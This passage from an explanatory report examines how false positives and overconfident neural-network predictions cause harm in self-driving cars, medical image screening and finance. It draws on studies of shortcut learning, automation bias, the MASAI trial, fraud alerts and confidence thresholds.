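Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, although she was walking steadily towards the SUV's lane. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians.

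The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it had introduced the pause because false alarms could otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not merely make one less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

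How much difference did the lost second make? From the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres away and moving at 43 mph when the pause began. If it had immediately braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. It would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, more time than it had left. Under that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so removing the pause alone would have helped only a little. (These estimates ignore the extra time that slower travel would have given her to move out of the way.)

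The earlier misclassifications therefore contributed more to the crash than the pause did. In a simulation, Uber's later software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began to brake more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the crash.

Uber had also switched off the SUV's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

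The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting. Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators contributed. The pause mattered too, because it left the operator to handle the cases in which the software delayed its response. People are bad at monitoring automated systems, especially ones that seldom fail, so the operator was the weakest available safeguard.

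The crash is limited evidence about CNNs. The first classification in the table came from radar, and the rest came from lidar. The investigators' report does not identify the type of network or give any confidence scores. It does document a filter that made a trade between braking unnecessarily and failing to brake for a person. Because the second error can kill someone, the threshold for braking should usually be low.

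Uber later removed the pause, kept Volvo's braking system switched on and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where false alarms might have been rare anyway.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars includes tests of braking for vehicles and pedestrians and tests meant to limit false activations, according to Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed to move the standard's main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. It said that current systems do not consistently brake in time to avoid contact at high speed or in low light. If carmakers respond by making their systems brake more readily, false alarms may increase unless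 the detectors also improve.

### Robots off the road

There is little evidence on the consequences of false positives in other robots. Melotti and colleagues present their work as relevant to robotics in general but tested it only on street scenes. The drone study described earlier counted false detections of people but did not record what a drone or its operator did in response.

In any case, the effects of false detections on roads would be a poor guide to their effects in other robots. A warehouse robot that stops for an object that isn't there may only block an aisle, and it can usually look again before moving. A drone that swerves to avoid a nonexistent object could hit a real one. Both could make the same number of false detections, so estimating the effects would require records of what each robot did next.

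## What do they cost in medical diagnosis?

A false positive on a medical scan usually takes weeks to resolve, because doctors order further tests before they treat anyone. The tests catch most of the errors, but they have drawbacks of their own, and the patient has to wait for the results.

### From a scan to a biopsy

In many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If they find something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. These may include a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a sample of tissue, usually with a needle. Occasionally a surgeon operates on something that turns out to be benign.

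In England, 68,664 women went for further checks after screening in 2023–24, and 16,677 of them had cancer, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025). The other 51,987, about three in four, had a false positive. The number of women screened rose by 10.3% the following year, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). If the false positive rate stayed the same, about 57,000 women would have had a false positive that year.

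The risk of a false positive adds up with repeated screening. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* puts the false-positive rate in Norway at 4.5% for a woman's first screen and 2.5% for each later one. For every 100,000 women who start at age 50, it estimates 14,700 false positives by age 69, or about one for every seven women.

People, not CNNs, made nearly all of these decisions, so the figures measure the existing rate of false positives and their consequences, not how many a CNN would add.

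Most women with a false positive never have an invasive test. According to the review *Mammographic screening*, the cumulative risk of having a procedure with a benign result is 3.9% for fine-needle sampling, 1.5% for a biopsy with a thicker needle and 0.9% for surgery, so about one woman in 110 has an operation she didn't need.

False positives can also cause lasting anxiety and put women off screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million screens, in which 77% of women returned for screening after a correct all-clear. After a false positive, 67% returned if a doctor had recommended a biopsy and 61% if a doctor had recommended an early repeat scan. After two false positives in a row, 56% returned. Other population data in the same review show a relative drop in return rates of only 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

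In those data, the women who did not return had about three times the odds of an interval cancer, one that appears between screening rounds. Part of that difference is expected, because screening can't detect cancer in a woman who doesn't attend. But a false positive can still contribute to a later missed cancer.

The direct cost to health services is modest. *Cost-Effectiveness of Breast Cancer Screening Using Digital Mammography in Canada* modelled annual screening from age 40 to 74, the most intensive schedule in the study. Following up recalls cost about $241 per woman over her lifetime, compared with $2,787 for the screening itself. The $241 appears to cover all recalls, including those that found cancer. It excludes costs to the woman, such as time off work.

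Screening programmes accept these harms to find cancers early. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to estimate that breast screening prevents about 10,660 deaths a year in the United States, or one for every 3,037 women screened.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A CNN can produce false positives for reasons a radiologist would not think of. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that accompanies a disease in its training data but is not part of the disease. Any cue that predicts the label lowers the training loss, whether or not it makes medical sense. For example, many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube doctors inserted to treat them. A network that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not been treated yet and raise false alarms about patients who have recovered but still have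 the tube.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

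Researchers trained DenseNet-121, a CNN, on combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new ones. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network's AUC of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test was high because the network could benefit from recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. Within either hospital alone, the network did no better than the 0.815 it scored in Indiana, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is not evidence that it failed to cope with a new hospital.

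A second CNN, trained only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One of its cues was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the network used this shortcut by building training sets that differed only in how they divided pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

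| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on, but the networks trained on unbalanced data all did worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence of a causal link, although the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

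For a screening test, the researchers set the threshold low enough to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. In Indiana, the original network then caught 38 of the 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia. Only 1.3% of the X-rays it flagged were pneumonia cases, largely because pneumonia was rare and the threshold was low. The false-positive rate was almost the same at the NIH, where the network was trained.

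Zech and colleagues also reported calibration. On a plot of actual against predicted pneumonia rates, a calibrated network has a slope of 1. A network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays had a slope of 0.047 on NIH X-rays. If the plot is roughly a straight line, even a score close to 1 meant at most about a 6% chance of pneumonia. The network was overconfident in the direction that produces false positives, though the slope does not show how many X-rays received high scores.

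The difference in base rates was probably a bigger cause than any misreading of the lungs. Labelling also differed. An X-ray from Mount Sinai was labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which made pneumonia look more common there.

Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain these results. The researchers stopped training when performance on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals stopped improving, and they also distinguish the problem from overfitting. More X-rays from those hospitals would have contained the same shortcut.

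### A marker in the corner of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so a network could classify the images by any difference between the collections instead of by signs of the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach with a DenseNet-121. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from an online COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from scientific papers, with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. Their second used two Spanish collections from the same region, which should have been more alike than the two sources in the first.

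| Training data | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Spanish collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

At new hospitals, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Much simpler models showed the same drop, which suggests that the network's size did not cause it.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see which features affected the network's output. X-rays carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. The team swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray and recorded the network's logit each time.

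| X-ray | Score with own marker | Score with other marker |
|---|---|---|
| Without COVID-19 | 0.000001 | 0.498 |
| With COVID-19 | 0.99995 | 0.988 |

The scores are the logits converted to probabilities. The marker multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient's X-ray by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. On another negative X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by more than 600.

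These examples are more useful here than the AUCs alone because they include scores. Neither exchange moved a score across 0.5, and the healthy patient's X-ray ended up near 0.5, so it was not a confident false positive. But the effect on the logit was so large that a marker combined with a few other misleading cues could plausibly have produced one.

Testing at another hospital may not expose every shortcut. The same kind of network could identify a patient's sex, or the direction the X-ray beam passed through the chest, with an AUC of at least 0.949 on data it had not been trained on. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both the training and test data, a network can rely on it and still pass the external test.

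### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it. If such marks are common in training images of melanoma, a network may learn to associate the ink with cancer.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether surgical ink on the skin affects the diagnoses of a CNN approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

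| Images | Melanomas detected | False positives among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 |

The moles were the same in every row, so the extra 41 false positives must come from the ink or some other small difference between the photographs. Cropping cut false positives well below the number for unmarked moles. This suggests that the surrounding skin contributed to false positives even without ink, although the drop could also be because cropping makes the mole fill more of the picture.

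The network's melanoma scores rose when ink was present, so the false positives came with higher scores. The published summary does not give the size of the increase, so these false positives may not have been very confident. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to make a benign mole a false positive.

Scale bars can also cause false positives. In a follow-up by the same group, described by Physician's Weekly, four types of scale bar placed over the images reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network labelled every benign mole as melanoma. Clinics can avoid ink and scale bars, as the two studies recommend, but other cues may be harder to notice. Zech and colleagues discovered only after their experiments that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with inverted colours.

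### Later tests

A network's performance can also fall within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the original set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a set that continued until January 2022. The lower AUC means that the network ranked patients less accurately, but it does not show whether the network produced more false positives or how confident they were.

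*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) retrospectively tested breast-screening software on 46 three-dimensional mammograms from women whose cancers appeared after a negative screening. The software rated each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious places on those rated 8 or higher. It marked the actual site of the cancer in 16 examinations and the wrong place in 11.

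Those 11 examinations would count as successes in a tally of correctly flagged women, because each had a raised score and a real cancer. But the marked spot was healthy tissue, so each was both a false positive and a miss, and a radiologist who checked only that spot would not see the cancer. All of the women had cancer, so the test cannot show how often the software gives a high score to a healthy woman.

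### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Radiologists can reject a network's false positive, as long as they don't trust the software more than their own reading. The tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it is called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

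| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which is the direction that leads to false positives.

The effect in practice is probably smaller. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. And a radiologist who changes a rating from "negative" to "benign" has made an error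 on the scale but would not recall the woman with either rating.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by using real errors from commercial software. The software searches brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software produced false positives on ten of the scans, mostly by flagging harmless loops or widenings of a blood vessel.

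The table shows how the radiologists judged those false positives. Each group had three radiologists, so each number is out of 30.

| Radiologists | "Certainly no aneurysm", without → with software | Follow-up MRI recommended, without → with software |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year of neuroradiology | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

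Only the changes among the least experienced were statistically significant. Their extra recommendations were for MRI scans, which are not invasive. They recommended a catheter angiogram, which carries a risk of complications, only once with the software and once without it.

The same three beginners found every real aneurysm with the software and 69% without it. The software also added false positives, but the trade may have been worthwhile because a burst aneurysm can kill. All three groups read faster with the software. False positives appeared alongside real aneurysms more often in the experiment than they do in practice. Participants also had to look at the software's findings first, which may have increased its influence.

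Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding from the software even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk if they were wrong. One said referring doctors also become uneasy when they hear of such a finding. A false positive can therefore lead to another scan even when the radiologist recognises it as false, much as the Kenwood alert led to an armed response after staff had cancelled it.

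Neither experiment tested whether radiologists are more likely to accept an AI error when the AI reports higher confidence. Dratsch and colleagues measured how confident the radiologists were in their own ratings, and Kim and colleagues asked radiologists how certain they were about each artery. Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each AI output as a safeguard, according to Medical Xpress (2023). That could help if the probabilities are calibrated, but radiologists might be more likely to accept a false positive shown with a probability of 0.95. Showing radiologists the same wrong finding with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 would test this.

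Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that doctors can also err by rejecting good advice from software.

Software can also mislead readers when it fails to mark a cancer. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Making software less sensitive to reduce false positives may therefore lead readers to miss some cancers that they would have found without it.

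### What happened when screening programmes used AI

The strongest evidence from practice is more favourable. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI software, Transpara, is based on a CNN, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, with the software's markings to help them.

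Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results on missed cancers and accuracy in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table combines these results with the detection rates in Sánchez's review and the false-positive rates reported by RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners.

| | With AI | Without AI |
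|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives, share of women | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with almost no increase in false positives. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI did not make them substantially more common.

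Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it is not yet clear how much the women benefited. The trial also tested only one product in one country's programme.

MASAI's use of the risk score probably helped limit the damage from the software's errors. If a healthy woman's mammogram received a high score, the immediate result was a second reading, which she would have had anyway under the old system. Only radiologists could recall her. The false-positive rate in the table is therefore for radiologists and software together, and the software alone may have flagged many more healthy women. These results also don't show whether the risk scores were calibrated.

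Less rigorous evidence suggests that AI can also reduce false positives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, cites a non-randomised study in which AI use was associated with 32% fewer false positives and 17% more cancers found, compared with 29% more in MASAI. Without random assignment, other changes in the programme or in the women attending could explain part of the study's results.

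Some systems work without a radiologist or eye specialist to check the image. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, the eye disease in Njieutcheu Tassi's medical example. Among 900 people, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, so it gave a false positive to about 9% of those without the disease, roughly six times the rate in MASAI. The two rates are for different diseases and tests, and a false positive for retinopathy would normally lead to an eye examination rather than a biopsy. These error rates do not show whether the software was overconfident.

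Hospitals have also adopted software without such a trial. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which analyzes patients' records instead of images, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that about 88% of its alerts were false positives and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so such an error rate is hard for them to notice.

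## What do they cost in finance?

The cost of a false positive is easier to measure in finance than in medicine because the loss is usually monetary. But CNNs are used relatively little in finance, and most of the well-documented false alarms come from other kinds of system.

### Where CNNs are used

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of the firms' uses of AI. Transformers came second with 10%, followed by random forests and decision trees. CNNs appear only in a list of other model types, without a percentage. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud.

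Generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported in the next survey, in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). However, the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since the previous survey, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

Trees are popular partly because most financial data come in tables, with columns such as income and payment amount. A CNN's filters detect patterns among neighbouring values, which suits images but not most tables, where the order of the columns is usually arbitrary. CNNs are better suited to images of identity documents, faces, handwritten cheques or price charts. They can also process card payments if someone first arranges a customer's recent payments in a grid.

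| Use | What the system looks for | Result of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Fraud | The bank declines a good payment |
| Identity documents and faces | Fakes and impostors | An honest customer can't open or enter an account |
| Cheque deposits | Fraud | The bank holds back a customer's own money |
| Price charts | A coming rise | A trader buys a stock that then falls |

### The credit-score example

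In Njieutcheu Tassi's example, a client gets a good credit score but cannot repay. The bank then has to spend money on collection, and it could collapse if it has enough such clients. This error is a false positive if the bank treats repayment as the positive outcome. If it treats default as positive, a false positive is a bad score for someone who would repay.

| Error | If "positive" means a sound borrower | If "positive" means a defaulter |
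|---|---|---|
| Good score for someone who can't repay | False positive | Miss |
| Bad score for someone who would repay | Miss | False positive |

Swapping the labels changes the model's false-positive rate but not the bank's losses. Suppose the bank earns $600 when a client repays a loan and loses $5,000 when the client doesn't. By the threshold rule, it should lend only if the chance of repayment is above about 89%. At a score of 0.95, it expects an average profit of 0.95 × $600 − 0.05 × $5,000 = $320 per loan. If only 85% of clients with that score repay, the bank loses an average of $240 per loan.

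The opposite error is harder to detect because a bank finds out which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can therefore check the model's calibration directly only on the people it accepted.

### A CNN that reads price charts

In *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2021) trained CNNs on pictures of stock-price charts instead of testing patterns traders had already named. The patterns the networks found predicted returns more accurately than standard trend signals. Patterns learned from American stocks worked about as well in other countries, which suggests that the networks had not simply memorised their training data.

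Dixon and Zeng repeated the experiment in *How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?* (2024) and published the network's average probabilities. Their charts use three columns of pixels for each trading day, one each for the opening price, the range between the day's low and high, and the closing price. Bars underneath show the trading volume. A five-day chart is 15 pixels wide and 32 high.

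The network learned from 1993–2000 charts to predict whether a stock would rise over the next five trading days. Dixon and Zeng then tested it on 2001 to 2019 without retraining it, sorting the stocks into ten groups by their predicted chance of a rise. The table shows five of the groups.

| Group | Average predicted chance of a rise | Share that rose | Annualised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.29 | 44% | −32% |
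| Third | 0.42 | 49% | −2% |
| Fifth | 0.46 | 51% | 7% |
| Eighth | 0.53 | 52% | 19% |
| Highest | 0.64 | 56% | 48% |

Dixon and Zeng wanted to know which patterns the network had learned, but their figures also serve as a rough calibration test. The network was overconfident at both ends. In the highest group, it predicted an average 64% chance of a rise, but 56% of the stocks rose. In the lowest group, it predicted a 29% chance, but 44% rose.

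About 44% of the stocks in the highest group were false positives, yet the group made a large profit before trading costs. A trader who buys many stocks can be wrong about nearly half of them and still profit if the gains on the others are big enough.

The overconfidence did not cost this strategy anything either, because the strategy used the probabilities only to rank stocks and put the same amount of money into every stock in a group. Moving all the probabilities closer to 0.5 without changing their order would have left every trade the same.

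### Betting too much on an inflated probability

Overconfidence would matter to a trader who put more money on stocks with higher probabilities. The Kelly criterion, a rule from the 1950s for choosing the size of a bet, gives a simple example. Suppose each bet either doubles the stake or loses it, the chance of winning is p, and the trader stakes a fraction f of the money available each time. The average growth per bet, on a logarithmic scale, is:

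growth = p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

Growth is highest when f = 2p − 1. Suppose a trader uses the probabilities from the highest group, starts with $100 and wins 56 of 100 bets.

| Probability used to choose the stake | Stake | Money after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (actual) | 12% | $206 |
| 0.64 (predicted) | 28% | $53 |

Both rows have the same wins and losses. The trader who trusts the network's probability loses almost half the money, even though the bets are favourable, because each loss takes too much of what is left. When the true chance of winning is 56%, staking more than about 24% of the remaining money on each bet loses money in the long run.

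Stocks rarely double or become worthless in a week, and a real trader would spread the money over many stocks, so the actual losses would differ. The example shows only that a modest overestimate can turn a profitable signal into a losing one.

### When markets change

The probabilities from Dixon and Zeng are averages over 19 years, so they don't show whether the network became more overconfident as the market grew less like the one it was trained on. Calculating the same table for each year would test this.

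Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*, tested a chart-reading CNN on a longer period, from 2001 to 2025. Buying the stocks it rated highest and betting against those it rated lowest earned 61% a year before costs. The Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's return with how much that return varies, was 4.46. Dixon and Zeng's version with the same 20-day charts had earned 74% a year up to 2019, with a Sharpe ratio of 7.10. The patterns may have worked less well after 2019, but the two studies selected their stocks differently. Even a real fall in profit would not show that calibration had worsened.

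These profits would also be hard to collect. When Dixon and Zeng gave larger companies more weight, the annual return of their five-day strategy fell from 80% to 23%. Chen and colleagues' newer vision model had higher returns than the CNN, but they were 14% a year among the stocks easiest to trade and 119% among the hardest.

There is even less evidence on CNN calibration under changing fraud patterns. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) tracks a CNN's calibration as its data change, but the CNN classifies images unrelated to finance.

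### Declined payments and rejected documents

Very few card payments are fraudulent. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses a public set of 284,807 European card transactions, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. Its detector caught 83% of the fraud and flagged 0.1% of the good payments. At these rates, it would catch about 143 of the 173 frauds in 100,000 payments and raise 100 false alarms, so about two in five alarms would be false. If it flagged 1% of good payments instead, at least 85% of its alarms would be false, even if it caught every fraud.

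This detector used logistic regression, not a CNN. The researchers chose it over boosted trees because the trees' scores saturated at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which left no way to set a stricter threshold. A CNN with inflated logits could have the same problem. If thousands of payments score 0.99999, a bank that can review only a hundred has little basis for choosing among them.

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven systems that check identity documents. Only one met the target for rejecting fakes, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that a system from the company Incode wrongly rejected 0.6% of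 genuine documents and accepted 13.79% of fakes. If 1% of 100,000 applicants used fakes, this system would reject 594 honest applicants and catch 862 of the 1,000 fakes.

Face checks also had mixed results. DHS tested 16 systems that compare a selfie with an identity document, and five met all of DHS's goals, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Document checks worked better or worse depending on the type of document, the state that issued it and the phone used, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. This looks like distribution shift, and some of the products probably use CNNs. But these results describe whole products, so they don't show how much a CNN contributed to the errors or whether it was confident when it was wrong.

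### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. The available figures for false alarms come from industry, not from regulators or academic studies, and they differ. Liminal's *The State of AML Compliance in 2026* (2026) reports that a quarter of banks have a false-positive rate above 40%. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a page from a company that sells monitoring software, claims that 90% to 95% of alerts are false.

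If three-quarters of banks have a rate of 40% or less, the two sources are probably measuring different things. It is also hard to establish that an alert was false, because a bank that closes an alert without reporting it may have missed a real crime, and a report to the authorities doesn't prove that a crime occurred.

Checking alerts takes time, whatever the exact false positive rate. In Liminal's survey, 53% of respondents spent at least an hour on each alert, and a quarter spent four hours or more.

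Neither figure is specific to CNNs. Retail Banker International attributes the false alarms to older systems that follow fixed rules, such as flagging every transfer above a certain amount. Such a rule gives no probability, so it can produce many false positives without being overconfident in the sense used here.

### A million frozen accounts

Among these examples, false fraud alerts did the most documented harm at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that the bank had frozen more than 1 million accounts because a "faulty automated filter" had flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks, according to My Compliance Resource's *CFPB Slams Wells Fargo $3.7 Billion for a Range of UDAAP Violations*.

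The $3.7 billion in that headline also covers misconduct over car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees. Wells Fargo owed each customer with a frozen account at least $150, according to *CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7 Billion*. If every account belonged to a different customer, the minimum was about $150 million, or 4% of the $3.7 billion. The $150 million does not measure customers' losses, such as the cost of a missed rent payment.

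Much of the harm came from the bank's response to the alerts. It could often have held the suspicious deposit without freezing the rest of the customer's money. The CFPB has since barred Wells Fargo from freezing a whole account when a smaller step would prevent further fraud, according to the consultancy Klaros. It also barred Bank of America from freezing accounts solely because of an automated fraud filter. Both restrictions would limit the damage from a false positive, whatever its confidence score.

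The CFPB describes Wells Fargo's system only as a filter, so the case is not evidence about CNNs. The harm from false fraud alerts is well documented, but the claim that overconfident CNNs cause financial losses is still an inference. It is based on the overconfidence in Dixon and Zeng's historical test and on calculations like the betting example, not on a known loss at a bank or trading firm.

Trading firms have little reason to publish such losses. Kelly also works for the investment firm AQR, and Jiang and colleagues disclose only that the firm "may or may not" use similar methods. Britain may soon have better records. The Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Those reports would need to include the type of model and the score it gave to show whether overconfidence was involved.

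## Can confident errors be caught before anyone acts on them?

A wrong prediction does no harm if the system rejects it before acting on it. The simplest way is to accept only predictions with a confidence above a threshold, and otherwise to ask a person, check another sensor or fall back on a safe default such as slowing down.

In a paper presented in 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that the softmax value of the predicted class is a good baseline score for detecting errors, according to *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022). A network's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones, even if both are too confident.

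Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold removes the least confident errors first and leaves the most confident ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, measured this for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. A threshold that kept 95% of the network's correct predictions also kept 43.3% of its wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
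| Accepted | 8,959 | 247 |
| Rejected | 471 | 323 |

The confidence threshold reduced the error rate among accepted answers from 5.7% to 2.7%, but anyone who trusted those answers would still act on 247 errors. On CIFAR-100, the equivalent threshold let through 65.7% of the wrong answers, so the error rate fell only from 26.7% to about 20%. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but rejecting an error with a confidence of 0.99 also means rejecting every correct answer with a confidence of 0.99 or below.

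The threshold may also fail at another site. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a threshold for a system that classifies photographs of the retina, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted images.

| Test images | Share accepted | Accuracy of accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 88% | 94.7% |
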